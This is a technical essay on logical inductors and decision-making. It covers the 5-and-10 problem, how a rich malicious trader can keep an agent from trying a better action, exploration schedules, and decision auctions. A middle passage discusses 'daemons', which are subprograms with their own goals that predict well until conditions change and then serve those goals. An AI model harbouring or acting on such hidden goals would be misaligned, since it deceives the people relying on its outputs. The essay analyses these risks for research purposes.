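A single trial of 10 would ruin this trader. Each of the 100 contracts would pay a dollar, the trader would lose 98 cents on each, and the agent would choose 10 from then on. Unless the agent tries 10, nothing changes, even after a thousand rounds.

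The malicious trader could survive a few trials by betting more cautiously. Any price below 50 cents makes 5 look better, so it doesn't have to push the price down to 2 cents. At 40 cents, the other traders' 2 dollars buy five contracts, and the malicious trader risks 60 cents on each, or 3 dollars in all. After one trial it has 95 dollars, and the others have 5. Each further trial multiplies the others' money by 2.5, to 12.50, then 31.25, then about 78 dollars. After the fourth trial the malicious trader has about 22 dollars, which is too little to keep the price below 50 cents, and the agent switches to 10.

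If the price is below 50 cents and the other traders stake all their money, each trial at least doubles what they have. Even if the malicious trader started with a million times as much money as they had, 19 trials would be enough to end its control of the price. But as long as the agent follows the prices, it never tries the strategy.

### Why the criterion allows this

The criterion rules out a market only if some efficient trader can exploit it. The malicious trader doesn't exploit the market, because it makes no money. The traders on the other side can't exploit it either. They can pay 2 cents for contracts that would be worth a dollar if the agent took 10, but these contracts are void in every round. On the day of the bet, a dollar spent on them could still bring a gain of 49 dollars, because the deductive process has not yet ruled out that the agent takes 10. The next day it does, and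 the possible gain disappears. Buying more contracts doesn't help, because it proportionally increases the possible loss if 10 turns out to bring nothing.

The criterion puts some limit on how far the price can fall. Suppose the price of a contract on 10 fell towards zero over the rounds, from 1 cent to a tenth of a cent, then a hundredth, and so on. A trader that staked one dollar in each round would have a possible gain of 99 dollars, then 999, then 9,999, and would never be more than a dollar down. Exploitation depends on possible gains, so this trader would exploit the market even though no contract ever paid out. The price can therefore stay close to zero but can't tend to it. This doesn't help the agent, which goes wrong at any price below 50 cents.

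The market can be very wrong about 10 even though the prices of ordinary sentences all come out right. The agent takes 5 in every round and a long enough computation proves it, so the price of "the agent takes 5" tends to 1. The price of "the agent takes 10" tends to 0, and so does the price of "the agent takes 10 and gets a utility of 1". But the agent uses the ratio of these last two prices, dividing the second by the first. If they are 1 cent and 0.02 cents, both are within a cent of the truth, but the ratio is 2 per cent. If both were 1 cent, the ratio would be 100 per cent. The guarantees limit how far each price is from the truth, but they barely constrain the ratio of two prices that are both nearly zero.

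The theorems on bias have a similar gap. Garrabrant and colleagues measure the market's bias as a weighted average of its errors over a sequence of sentences that the axioms can settle. The weights, each between 0 and 1, can be larger for the cases of interest, but they must add up to infinity. Checking the market's estimates of the payoff from taking 10 would require giving weight only to rounds in which the agent takes 10. The agent never does, so the weights add up to zero and the theorems don't apply.

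The example also depends on when the bets are settled. Garrabrant assumes that the deductive process determines each round's action and utility in time for the next round. If it took longer, the 98 dollars at risk in round 1 would still count as a possible loss in round 2, and the malicious trader would have nothing to bet. The trader could get around this by betting only in rounds far enough apart. If the results of round n arrived by round 2n, for example, it could stake all its money in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which is ten of the first thousand rounds. The agent might then choose well in the other rounds, so the damage would be smaller, but it would continue indefinitely.

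Eisenstat raises a further condition in the replies. The rules of this game make it easy to prove that if the agent takes 10, its utility is 1, so an inductor that gave full weight to such proofs would price 10 correctly. He sees the example as illustrating harder problems, in which the agent has no such proof in time and has to generalise from experience.

### Whether such a trader is likely

A reader of Garrabrant's post, William_S, asked whether a trader with most of the wealth represents the basic difficulty, or whether the agent could fail in other ways too. Eisenstat replied that it is hard to work out precisely how money moves in a logical inductor over time, so researchers often have to resort to something like worst-case analysis, where they assume an adversarial trader has enough money and see what it could do. He expects problems found this way to correspond to real problems in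 superintelligent agents, but he calls this a difficult question.

The worst-case argument shows that the logical induction criterion alone isn't enough to prove that the price-following agent chooses well. It doesn't show how often a logical inductor would contain a malicious trader with enough money to keep a good strategy untried. A defender of the agent could fairly say that giving one such trader 98 per cent of the wealth is a very special choice.

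But a malicious trader doesn't have to start rich, since it can spend its winnings from bets on any other subject on contracts on 10. The forum post *Open question* describes a more general form of this danger. Someone searching for an algorithm with a good prediction record may find a *daemon*, a program with its own goals that predicts well because only good predictors survive. Under different conditions, it may stop predicting well and give answers that serve its goals. The post treats daemons as a real problem for Solomonoff's idealised predictor, and Eisenstat also cites hostile programs in that predictor as part of the reason for his view.

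The post suggests that the fastest program for any given problem probably contains no daemon, since a program that reasons about whether to predict well could save time by skipping that reasoning. Even if this is true, it doesn't protect a logical inductor, which includes every efficient trader rather than selecting the fastest program. Some of those traders are certainly malicious, but whether they ever have enough money to matter is an open question.

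Another post, *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, attributes a daemon's power to the agent's ignorance. In its example, an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune can either think about rockets itself or simulate an alien civilisation and ask for a design. The post models a design as a string of symbols, which works if a scrambling function turns it into a string starting with 100 zeros. The agent can easily check whether a design works but has no practical way to find one. The aliens know two working designs and send one that also serves their own ends. The agent checks that it works and builds it. If the agent had known everything the aliens knew, it could have ignored them and picked the best design itself. The post concludes that an ideal agent, which would learn every fact its own subprograms compute, might have nothing to fear. Logical inductors are not ideal in this sense,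 because traders can know the result of a computation before the market does, and the market at first learns of it only through their trades.

*Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system*, a follow-up by the same author, partly withdraws this conclusion. It argues that even the most efficient agents will probably contain daemons and will have to spend some resources on defence, much as a whale needs protection against cancer. One commenter finds it plausible that daemons contain further daemons without end. Another points out that the human visual system never seems to attempt a takeover, and doubts that a well-built mind would develop sophisticated daemons.

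These posts are informal, and none of them settles how common daemons would be. They also concern a more sophisticated threat than the one in the 5-and-10 example. The aliens have to know something the agent doesn't, and their rocket has to pass a test, while the malicious trader needs no special knowledge and its bets on 10 are never tested. Even if the market could learn everything the trader had computed, it might learn nothing about 10.

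The trader doesn't need to have goals, because a simple mistake has the same effect. Suppose a rich trader overrates an action, pricing its utility at 90 cents when it is really 10 cents. The agent takes the action, the contracts settle, and the trader loses 80 cents on each one it bought. If the trader instead underrates a good action, the agent avoids it and the trader loses nothing. The market therefore tends to correct prices that are too high, but may never correct prices that are too low. An agent with thousands of possible actions and an arbitrary list of traders would probably start out by underrating some of the good ones. This seems a better reason for concern than the chance of a hostile program with 98 per cent of the money, although the argument rests on plausibility and nobody has measured the effect.

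William_S also suggested a remedy. Before each decision, traders with enough money to bet on every action would join the market, so that it gave each action at least a small probability. He hoped that the malicious trader would then lose its wealth. Eisenstat answered that this wouldn't work, because the contracts are void whenever the agent doesn't take the action, whatever probability the market gave it. Suppose the new traders raise the price of "the agent takes 10" from 0.1 cents to 5 cents. The malicious trader can let the price of "the agent takes 10 and gets a utility of 1" rise from 0.002 cents to 0.1 cents, and the ratio of the two prices is still 2 per cent. The trader loses money only if the agent takes 10 from time to time, as it would under a policy of exploration.

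### A mistake or a preference

The example can also be read as showing no failure by the agent. On this reading, the order of the traders determines the agent's character, including its preferences, and an agent that always takes 5 has a strong preference for 5. The utility function that values 10 more highly therefore describes this agent poorly. Anyone who wants an agent that takes 10 can put the traders in a different order.

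This reading has some appeal for an outside observer who sees only what an agent does. The observer attributes preferences to the agent to predict its actions, and "it prefers 5" predicts every action in the example. Some agents may also have no stated utility function for their behaviour to contradict. Many different orders of traders satisfy the criterion, and it is reasonable to look to the order of traders for differences in character between agents that reason equally well.

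But the agent in the example does have a stated utility function, and its program uses that function in every decision. A second agent might face the same market prices but get a utility of 0.5 from taking 5 and nothing from taking 10. Both agents take 5 in every round, so an observer who saw only their behaviour would credit them with the same preference. If the first agent took 10 once, it would get a utility of 1, the malicious trader would lose its 98 dollars, and the agent would take 10 in every later round. If the second agent took 10 once, it would get nothing, the malicious trader would win the 2 dollars staked against it, and the agent would go back to taking 5.

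The first agent took 5 because of a false belief. The market estimated the utility of taking 10 at about 0.02, when it was actually 1. One good result changed that estimate but left the agent's program and utility function the same. It is therefore simpler to say that the agent wanted a high utility all along and learned how to get it than to say that it preferred 5 until the result changed what it wanted.

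In the 5-and-10 example, the traders who favour 10 have 2 dollars against their opponents' 98 in the first round, and the same in the thousandth, because being right about 10 never earns them anything. A defender of the preference reading might reply that if an agent's behaviour really clashed with its own beliefs, some wealthy trader would be pushing the other way, with a real chance to prevail eventually. That can happen in a market that settles its bets, but the traders who favour 10 have no such chance here.

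Reordering the traders would fix this example if a trader that valued 10 correctly came first and had most of the money. But to choose that order, a designer must already know that 10 is the better action, and the trader now in first place may still be wrong about the next untried action.

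## Exploring ever more rarely without stopping

A malicious trader can block a good action only for as long as the agent never takes it. In the 5-and-10 example, taking the 10 four times was enough to break the control of a trader that started with 98 of the market's 100 dollars. The obvious remedy is *exploration*, in which the agent sometimes takes an action to test it even though another looks better. But an agent that already knows the best action loses utility whenever it tries another. The case for exploration therefore depends on a schedule of trials that is frequent enough to defeat every malicious trader but rare enough that the agent loses almost no utility.

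### How often to explore

Suppose the agent tosses a biased coin in each round. With some small probability it takes the action that the market values less, and otherwise it follows the prices. (If there are more than two actions, it picks one of the others at random.) A good schedule of probabilities has to meet two demands:

- The expected number of trials, which is the sum of the probabilities over all rounds, must grow without limit. Otherwise a rich enough trader could pay for every trial that is ever likely to happen and still block the action.
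- The probability of a trial must tend to zero, so that the agent spends a vanishing share of its rounds on trials.

Meeting the second demand keeps the losses from exploration small only if each trial affects only its own round, and an action that does lasting damage affects later rounds too.

A fixed exploration rate of 1 per cent gives endless trials, but the average loss per round never falls. Once the agent has learned that 10 is better, it loses half a unit of utility each time it tries 5, or about 5,000 units over a million rounds. A schedule of 2⁻ⁿ (1/2 in round 1, 1/4 in round 2, 1/8 in round 3 and so on) gives too few trials. Its probabilities add up to 1, so the agent makes only one trial on average over all rounds, and has a 29 per cent chance of never making any.

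The schedule 1/n lies between these. It tends to zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no limit, because the terms after 1/2 can be grouped into the next two, the next four, the next eight and so on, and each group adds at least 1/2. Over a million rounds the agent makes about 14 trials and loses about 7 units of utility on them.

| Rounds so far | Expected trials at a fixed 1 per cent | Expected trials at 1/n | Expected trials at 2⁻ⁿ |
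|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.8 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 14.4 | 1 |

For about the first 700 rounds, the 1/n schedule gives more trials than the fixed rate. After that it falls far behind, because its total grows only like the natural logarithm of the number of rounds. Outside logical induction, a known method for repeated decision problems also returns to neglected actions at a roughly logarithmic rate, as *Musings on exploration* describes.

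### Striking only in rare rounds

The 1/n schedule meets both requirements as stated, but a malicious trader doesn't have to bet in every round. Suppose it bets against 10 only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent then explores in those rounds with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, as in the 2⁻ⁿ schedule, so the trader can expect to face one trial in total. The trader with 98 dollars loses control only after four trials, and the agent has about a 0.3 per cent chance of ever making four in these rounds.

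Only 19 of the first million rounds are powers of 2, but these may be the only rounds in which 5 and 10 bring different utilities. If so, the agent chooses wrongly in nearly every round in which its choice makes a difference.

Slowing the decline in the exploration probability doesn't help. If the agent explores with probability 1/log₂(n) in round n, the trader can bet in rounds 2², 2⁴, 2⁸, 2¹⁶ and so on, where the probabilities are again 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The same method works against any schedule that tends to zero and that a fast program can calculate. The trader bets once the probability has fallen below 1/2, again once it has fallen below 1/4, and so on.

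The attack is even more effective against an agent that explores without a coin. Such an agent takes 10 whenever the market's price for "the agent takes 10" is below the scheduled probability, say 1 cent. If the price stayed above 1 cent and the agent never took 10, traders could sell the sentence every round and keep the money. If the price stayed below 1 cent, the agent would take 10 every time and each buyer would make 99 cents or more. So the price hovers around 1 cent, much as the price of χ, the sentence about its own price, hovers around 50 cents. The agent takes 10 in about one round in a hundred, with no pattern a trader can use.

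Under the 1/n schedule, however, a rich trader can stop the agent from exploring in rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on by buying enough shares of "the agent takes 10" to hold the price just above 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The shares turn out worthless, but a trader that buys one share in each of these rounds loses only about 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar in all.

### Covering every set of rounds

Garrabrant's answer is to give every set of rounds that a trader could pick out a 1/n schedule of its own. Consider all the infinite sets of rounds that a fast program can recognise, such as the even rounds or the powers of 2. Give each set X a positive weight p(X), so that the weights add up to 1. On its k-th member, the set X contributes p(X)/k to the probability of a trial, and in rounds outside X it contributes nothing. The agent explores in round n with the total probability

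ε(n) = the sum of p(X)/k over all sets X that contain n, where n is the k-th member of X

With only three sets, the sums for two neighbouring rounds look like this:

| Set of rounds | Weight | Contribution in round 1,023 | Contribution in round 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 1/2 | 1/2 × 1/1,023 | 1/2 × 1/1,024 |
| Even rounds | 1/4 | none | 1/4 × 1/512 |
| 2, 4, 8, 16, … | 1/4 | none | 1/4 × 1/10 |
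| Probability of a trial | | 0.05 per cent | 2.6 per cent |

The agent is about 50 times as likely to explore in round 1,024, because a trader that bets only in rounds that are powers of 2 would be placing just its tenth bet.

A computer can run the full scheme the way TradingFirm handles its traders. Each program has half the weight of the one before it, and one more program joins each round. If several programs recognise the same set, p(X) is their combined weight. A set whose program joins late loses only finitely many contributions, which doesn't affect the argument.

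The schedule gives endless trials on every listed set. The expected number of trials on the members of X is at least

p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

and this has no limit, however small p(X) is.

The probability of a trial also tends to zero. To get it below 1 per cent, we can choose finitely many sets that together have at least 99.5 per cent of the weight. The remaining sets contribute at most 0.5 per cent in any round, since 1/k is at most 1. Once each chosen set has had more than 200 members, each contributes less than p(X)/200, so together they contribute less than 0.5 per cent. The same reasoning works for any target. The method is called *density-zero exploration* because the share of rounds that the agent spends exploring tends to zero.

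The earlier attack fails here because no fast program can recognise the rounds it needs. Those rounds do exist, because the probabilities still tend to zero and so fall below 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on in some sequence of rounds. But if a fast program could recognise them, they would form a listed set, and the probabilities on them would have to add up to infinity, whereas these add up to less than 1.

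This reasoning assumes that a fast trader can pick out only sets that a fast program can recognise. But traders also see the market's prices, which may take far longer to compute than any trader has. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the rules a trader can use to weight rounds form a larger class when they can depend on prices. A trader could use prices to look for rounds with few trials, by striking for the k-th time only when the price of "the agent explores in this round" was below 2⁻ᵏ. If those prices were accurate, the expected number of trials across all its strikes would be at most one.

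The repair is to list price-dependent rules as well, which is how *A difficulty with density zero exploration* sets up the schedule. The agent sees the day's prices before it acts, so it can work out which rules apply. Because orders must be continuous, a rule may select a round only to some degree w(n) between 0 and 1. One can then replace 1/k by

w(n) / (1 + w(1) + w(2) + … + w(n))

If the degrees add up to infinity, so do these fractions, by a standard result about series. The fractions also tend to zero, so the schedule still meets both requirements. For example, a rule that always selects to degree 1/2 gives 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on.

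### How long the trials take

Suppose a malicious trader loses one stake at each trial and has enough money for 100. At a fixed rate of 1 per cent, the expected number of trials reaches 100 after 10,000 rounds. Under the 1/n schedule, the expected number after N rounds is about ln N + 0.58, so we need

N = e^(100 − 0.58) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁴³

A computer that got through a billion rounds a second would take about 5 × 10²⁶ years.

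The wait is much shorter if the trader's opponents reinvest their winnings, as they do in the 5-and-10 example. It takes four trials to defeat the trader with 98 dollars, and the agent can expect to have made them by round 31 under the 1/n schedule, or by round 400 at 1 per cent. It takes 19 trials to defeat a trader with a million times its opponents' money, which means about 100 million rounds at 1/n, or 1,900 at 1 per cent. Each further trial multiplies the wait at 1/n by about 2.7.

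These figures are for a trader that bets in every round. The full schedule may take far longer for a trader that strikes only in rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on. If this set of rounds has a weight of 1/100, it adds 1/100 of an expected trial at the first strike, 1/200 at the second and so on, for a total of about 0.035 in the first million rounds. After a thousand strikes, the total is 0.075 and the round number has 302 digits. Reaching one expected trial takes 1.5 × 10⁴³ strikes. If the weight is one in a million, which is high for a set that takes more than a few words to describe, the number of strikes needed has more than 400,000 digits. Other sets that contain some of the same rounds also add to these totals, but the amount depends on the arbitrary order of the list.

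One response is that the agent doesn't have to go through all these rounds itself. A commenter on *Musings on exploration* reads the rounds as decisions by a series of ever larger agents, each of which learns mostly from the trials of simpler ones. An agent with a brain of size 10¹⁰⁰⁰ could simulate one with a brain of size 10⁹⁹⁹ and see what happened when it took 10. The post's author agrees that this could make learning faster than it looks, but says it doesn't reduce the amount of exploration. Somebody still has to run the trials, and 10⁴³ of even the simplest rounds is more than anyone could simulate.

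### A trader that bets less and less

The argument so far has assumed that a malicious trader loses at least some fixed amount at each trial, but the trader could risk less each time. With 98 dollars, it could risk at most 49 dollars until the first trial, another 24.50 until the second, another 12.25 until the third, and so on. It would then never run out of money, however many trials there were.

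But it would lose control of the price. Suppose its opponents start with 2 dollars and stake everything at a price just below 50 cents, where buyers and sellers risk nearly equal amounts. The malicious trader has to match them:

| Trials so far | Opponents stake (dollars) | Malicious trader will risk at most (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 49 |
| 1 | 4 | 24.50 |
| 2 | 8 | 12.25 |
| 3 | 16 | 6.13 |

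After three trials the malicious trader still has 84 dollars, but it won't risk enough to hold the price down. So endless trials don't necessarily bankrupt it. The proof should instead show that if the price of a good action stayed too low, some opposing trader could make unlimited gains from a limited stake. The logical induction criterion rules out such gains, no matter who holds the price down or how they divide their money.

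### Dividing by a small number

The general theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues rule out a price that stays too low if the agent explores at a fixed rate. Suppose it takes 10 only when its coin flip requires it, in 1 per cent of rounds. The theorem on frequencies, which gave a price of 10 cents for an unpredictable digit of pi, then implies that the prices of "the agent takes 10" and "the agent takes 10 and gets a utility of 1" both approach 1 cent. Their ratio therefore approaches 1, and the agent switches to 10.

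When the rate tends to zero, the same theorem guarantees almost nothing. It requires only that the difference between the price and the true probability shrink to zero, and because the true probability is also shrinking to zero, a price of zero or of ten times the true probability would meet that requirement. In round 1,000,000 of the 1/n schedule, a trial has a probability of one in a million, so to get the ratio right to within 10 percentage points, the market would have to price "takes 10 and gets a utility of 1" to within about a ten-millionth of a dollar. *Musings on exploration* cites a similar general result for another class of estimators, in which the possible error of a conditional estimate is an ordinary error divided by the probability of the condition.

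The theorem on bias fails in a similar way, because it requires only that the weighted average of the market's errors keep returning to zero. Suppose the market prices "takes 10 and gets a utility of 1" at zero in every round. Over a million rounds it is wrong about 14 times, so its average error is about 14 in a million and keeps falling. The market meets the theorem's condition even though its conditional price for 10 is as wrong as possible. Giving weight only to rounds with trials would expose the error, but the weights must be fixed before the coin lands.

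Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a market that hasn't yet learned how "and" works might price ψ at 1 cent and "φ and ψ" at 12 cents. The ratio of these prices would make the probability of φ given ψ 1,200 per cent, so they cap the ratio at 1. They also set it to 1 when the price of ψ is zero. As a result, if the price of "the agent takes 10" fell to exactly zero, the market would expect the best possible result from 10, and the agent would try it. To prevent this, a malicious trader has to keep that price slightly above zero.

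The theorem on conditioning doesn't help either, because it covers a condition added permanently to the axioms. The agent instead conditions on a new sentence each round, and that sentence usually turns out to be false.

### An opposing trader that makes the profit

The theorems don't supply the missing step, so the proof has to describe the opposing trader directly, which is possible in the 5-and-10 game. Suppose the malicious trader holds the price of a contract on 10 at 50 cents or less in infinitely many rounds, the schedule covers this set of rounds, and the result of each round is known before the next. The opposing trader buys one contract in each of these rounds. The contract is void unless there is a trial, in which case 10 brings a utility of 1 and the opposing trader gains at least 50 cents.

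The difficulty is in building the contract. The number of shares to sell is one price divided by another, and the rules for orders forbid division by a number that may be arbitrarily close to zero. The trader could avoid the division by scaling the whole contract down by the price of "takes 10". But that price might be about 1/n, and then the trials would become rarer while the winnings from each one shrank at the same rate. The expected winnings would add up like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which never exceeds 2. (Decision markets can offset this by scaling up the payments on rare trials.)

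A small change solves the problem. In its k-th bet, the trader divides by the price of "takes 10" or by 2⁻ᵏ, whichever is larger, which the rules allow. This changes the contract only when the price is below 2⁻ᵏ. The contract then has a cost when there is no trial, but it is less than 2⁻ᵏ dollars, so all such costs total less than a dollar. To keep its order continuous, the trader buys the full contract at 50 cents or less and smoothly reduces the amount to nothing at 60 cents.

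The trader is never down more than about 2 dollars, counting the one contract still open. With a fair coin-tossing device, the agent makes infinitely many trials in these rounds with probability 1, because the tosses are independent and the probabilities of a trial add up to infinity. The trader's gains therefore have no limit, and it exploits the market. A logical inductor cannot be exploited, so from some round on the price stays above 50 cents and the agent chooses 10.

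This proves the claim for a simple game, assuming the market can receive the results of coin tosses. If 10 brought a utility of 1 only seven times in ten, a trader that bought one contract every time could go deep into debt during a long losing run. It would have to stake a fraction of its money instead, and the proof would need more care. The general claim, for any efficient trader and any sequence of decisions, relies on the expectation that such fixes always work.

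### When results come late

An agent without a coin explores only when market prices trigger it, so one must also show that it explores infinitely often. The proof again uses a trader that would profit if the agent stopped. Suppose the market prices "the agent explores in round n" at about 1/n, but the agent never explores after some round. A trader that sells one share in each round takes in about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … dollars, which grows without limit, and pays out on only finitely many shares. This would exploit the market, so the agent cannot stop exploring.

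*A difficulty with density zero exploration* shows how the argument fails when results arrive late. Suppose the market doesn't learn whether the agent explored in round n until round 2n. By round 1,000, a trader that sells a share in every round has about 500 unsettled shares, and may owe a dollar on each. Its possible debt grows without limit, so it doesn't count as exploiting the market, even if every share turns out worthless. If it waits for each result before selling again, it sells in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and takes in 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 dollars. Selling fractions of shares doesn't help. If the trader keeps its open debts below some fixed sum C, it can take in at most C dollars from round 1, C/2 from rounds 2 and 3, C/4 from rounds 4 to 7, and so on, for a total of at most 2C.

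The post still predicted that the trials would go on forever, and a note later added at the top withdrew the objection. The note requires only that the market get good feedback on a subset of the rounds in question, which it does when those rounds are spaced widely enough.

With the full schedule, this condition is enough. The widely spaced rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on are also a set on the list, with their own weight. If that weight is p and the prices reflect the schedule, the trader that waits for each result can sell at p, p/2, p/3, p/4 and so on, instead of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its total income then has no limit, even though it never has more than one share open. The sets that Garrabrant added to stop a trader from exploiting rare rounds thus also help a trader that has to wait for its money.

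This argument assumes, without proof, that the difference between the price of "the agent explores" and the scheduled probability stays small relative to that probability. The theorem on frequencies guarantees only that the difference tends to zero. The agent's own rule offers some support, because the agent explores whenever the price falls below the scheduled probability. In a round without a trial, the seller was therefore paid at least that much, which is all the seller needs if trials stop. A full proof would still have to reconcile the rule's abrupt switch at the scheduled probability with the requirement that traders' orders be continuous. It would also need a rule for what an agent with several actions does when more than one price is too low.

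### Letting doubt set the rate

Density-zero exploration fixes its schedule in advance, so the agent keeps trying 5 long after it has strong reason to prefer 10. *Thompson sampling*, a standard method for agents that learn by trial, makes exploration depend on the agent's uncertainty instead. The agent assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses about its surroundings. In each round, it draws one hypothesis at random according to these probabilities and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true.

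Suppose the agent gives a probability of 98 per cent to the hypothesis that 10 brings nothing in rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 2 per cent to the hypothesis that 10 always brings a utility of 1. In each of those rounds the agent takes 10 with a probability of 2 per cent, however rare the rounds have become. The first trial comes after 50 such rounds on average, and it refutes the wrong hypothesis. The agent needs no list of sets, and it stops the trials once the remaining hypotheses agree on the best action.

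The method works this way if the true hypothesis starts with positive probability. A logical inductor doesn't come with hypotheses of this kind. For example, the trader that buys the cheaper of φ and "not not φ" makes no prediction about what 10 would bring, and its wealth doesn't indicate how often the agent should follow it. To get the same benefit from a market, an agent would need some other way to give a trader with 2 per cent of the money an occasional chance to choose the action.

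## Auctioning the decision so that blocking a strategy costs money

An auction can give a program with little money an occasional chance to choose the action. In a *decision auction*, programs bid for the right to decide what the agent does next. The highest bidder pays its bid, the agent follows its recommendation, and the bidder receives the reward. To keep the agent from a good strategy, a program must win round after round, paying more each time than the good strategy would bring. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) build a theory of rational choice around such auctions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. They point out that maximising expected utility by a logical inductor's prices fails for the reason Garrabrant gave.

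### Promises and records

In each round the agent chooses one option from a finite list and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent doesn't take. The agent also states an estimate of the reward it is about to get. Each program, which the paper calls a hypothesis, similarly recommends an option and promises a reward. A program *outpromises* the agent in any round where its promise is higher than the agent's estimate.

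The theory sets two conditions. The agent must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. If e(t) is its estimate in round t and r(t) the reward it gets, the average

(1/T) × [(e(1) − r(1)) + (e(2) − r(2)) + … + (e(T) − r(T))]

must be at most zero in the limit as T grows. This alone constrains almost nothing, since an agent that always estimates 0 can choose as badly as it likes.

The other condition requires evidence against any program that keeps promising more. The agent tests a program by taking the option it recommends. If M is the set of tests and h(t) is the program's promise, its record up to round T is

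the sum of r(t) − h(t) over all t in M up to T

The agent *covers* the program if the program outpromises it in only finitely many rounds, or if the record, checked only in the rounds where the program outpromises the agent, falls without limit. A *bounded rational inductive agent* meets the first condition and covers every program in some class, usually all programs that run within a given time limit.

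Suppose a strategy always yields 0.9, and one program always recommends it and promises 0.9. Every test confirms the promise, so the program's record stays at zero. The program may therefore promise more than the agent's estimate only finitely often, so from some round on the estimate is at least 0.9. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn at least 0.9 on average.

Oesterheld and colleagues show why the agent can't simply follow whichever program has brought the highest average reward. Suppose the agent chooses between rewards of 0.3 and 0.4 in odd rounds and between 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds. One program always picks the larger reward. Another picks the smaller reward if both are above 0.5, and otherwise the larger. If the agent happens to test the better program only in odd rounds and the worse one only in even rounds, their averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse program looks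 better. If each program instead promises a reward for each round, the better one can promise 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even rounds, and its choices earn those rewards.

### A blocker that has to keep paying

The auction is a way to build such an agent. Every program starts with no money and receives a small allowance each round. It bids its promise or all the money it has, whichever is less. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and uses the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner's money then changes as follows:

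new money = old money + allowance − bid + reward

The other programs only receive their allowances. Programs run out of money if they promise too much and rarely win if they promise too little. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Oesterheld explained that competition reduces the winner's profit, as in any market. If enough programs can calculate that an option yields 0.9, the winner bids 0.9 and breaks even.

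Now add a blocker with 100 units of money, which recommends an option that brings only 0.5. The honest program has 1 unit and bids 0.9. To win, the blocker has to bid more, say 0.91, and it gets back 0.5. Leaving out the allowances, their money develops like this:

| Round | Winning bid | Reward | Blocker's money afterwards | Honest program's money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 (blocker) | 0.5 | 99.59 | 1 |
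| 100 | 0.91 (blocker) | 0.5 | 59.00 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.91 (blocker) | 0.5 | 18.00 | 1 |
| 242 | 0.91 (blocker) | 0.5 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 243 | 0.90 (honest program) | 0.9 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 (honest program) | 0.9 | 0.78 | 1 |

However finely the blocker shades its bid, it loses more than 0.4 a round, so 100 units last at most 250 rounds.

In the auction, a program can bid only on the result of its own recommendation. If it wins, the agent follows the recommendation, and the reward settles the bet in the same round. If it loses, it keeps its money but the agent does something else. The auction has no equivalent of the malicious trader's contracts on 10, which became void when the agent took 5. In the 5-and-10 game, where 10 brings the maximum reward of 1, a blocker could at best bid 1 as well and win the ties. It would lose 0.5 a round and run out of its 98 units in fewer than 200 rounds,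 whereas the malicious trader in the prediction market still had all 98 dollars after a thousand rounds.

A program can become rich enough to block if its rivals are poor for a while. By bidding 0.1 for an option that brings 0.9, it gains 0.8 a round and has 100 units after 125 rounds. In those rounds the agent earned more than it estimated, and the program later spends this surplus on blocking.

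### New money for poor programs

Even an excellent program can lose all its money through bad luck in its first few tests. The agent therefore has to hand out money for free, and Oesterheld and colleagues put two requirements on the allowance A(n, i) that program number i receives in round n:

- For each program, the allowances over all rounds must add up to infinity.
- The total paid to all programs, averaged over the rounds so far, must tend to zero.

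These closely match the two requirements for an exploration schedule, that trials never stop and that their rate tends to zero. The paper's example, A(n, i) = 1/(n × i²), includes the same 1/n.

Both conditions on the agent follow from how money moves through the market. Money enters as allowances and rewards and leaves as winning bids, which are also the agent's estimates. No program's money falls below zero, so total estimates can exceed total rewards by at most the total allowances. In the example above, this is about 24 units over a million rounds. For coverage, suppose a program kept outpromising the agent but stopped winning. Its allowances would add up to a full unit, which is enough to back any promise, so it would win the next time it tried to outpromise the agent. The agent therefore tests it infinitely often. Whenever the program outpromises the agent, it must have less than 1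 unit, or it would have outbid the winner. Since its allowances grow without limit, its losses in tests must also grow without limit.

An allowance has an advantage over a coin toss because a program can save it. Suppose a program bids only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where the 1/n schedule gives too few trials. It collects about 0.69/i² units between consecutive bids, so it can pay for repeated tests without a special schedule for those rounds.

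A program can also save money to block a strategy. The first program on the list receives about 0.69 units between successive powers of 2, and blocking the strategy worth 0.9 costs it little more than 0.4. It can therefore block the strategy in every round numbered by a power of 2, forever, if no other program bids higher in those rounds. Both conditions still hold. The agent overestimates its reward in those rounds, but they are too rare to affect the average, and the honest program never promises more than the agent's estimate there, because that estimate is the blocker's bid. A blocker further down the list can do the same by spacing its bids more widely. The full exploration schedule protects such rare rounds, though very slowly, whereas the auction protects only the average over all rounds. If the agent's choice matters only in the rare rounds, none of the loss shows up in that average.

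The waiting times can also be as long as those for exploration. With the allowances in the paper's example, the tenth program on the list waits about 1.5 × 10⁴³ rounds for its first full unit. The conditions also permit a larger allowance of 1/(√n × i²), which gives the tenth program a full unit after about 2,600 rounds but raises the total given to all programs over the first million rounds from 24 units to about 3,300. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld describes this as the main trade-off in how fast such an agent learns. Good programs need money early, but giving every program more money also funds a lot of nonsense.

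### What such an agent learns

The basic theorem of Oesterheld and colleagues assumes that in every round some option is sure to bring at least L(t) if the agent takes it, and that an efficient program can identify that option and compute L(t) in time. Under these assumptions, the agent's average reward in the limit is at least the average of L(t). The proof is the argument given above for the strategy worth 0.9. So if the agent always has a safe option to walk away, nobody can keep extracting money from it through a series of bad deals.

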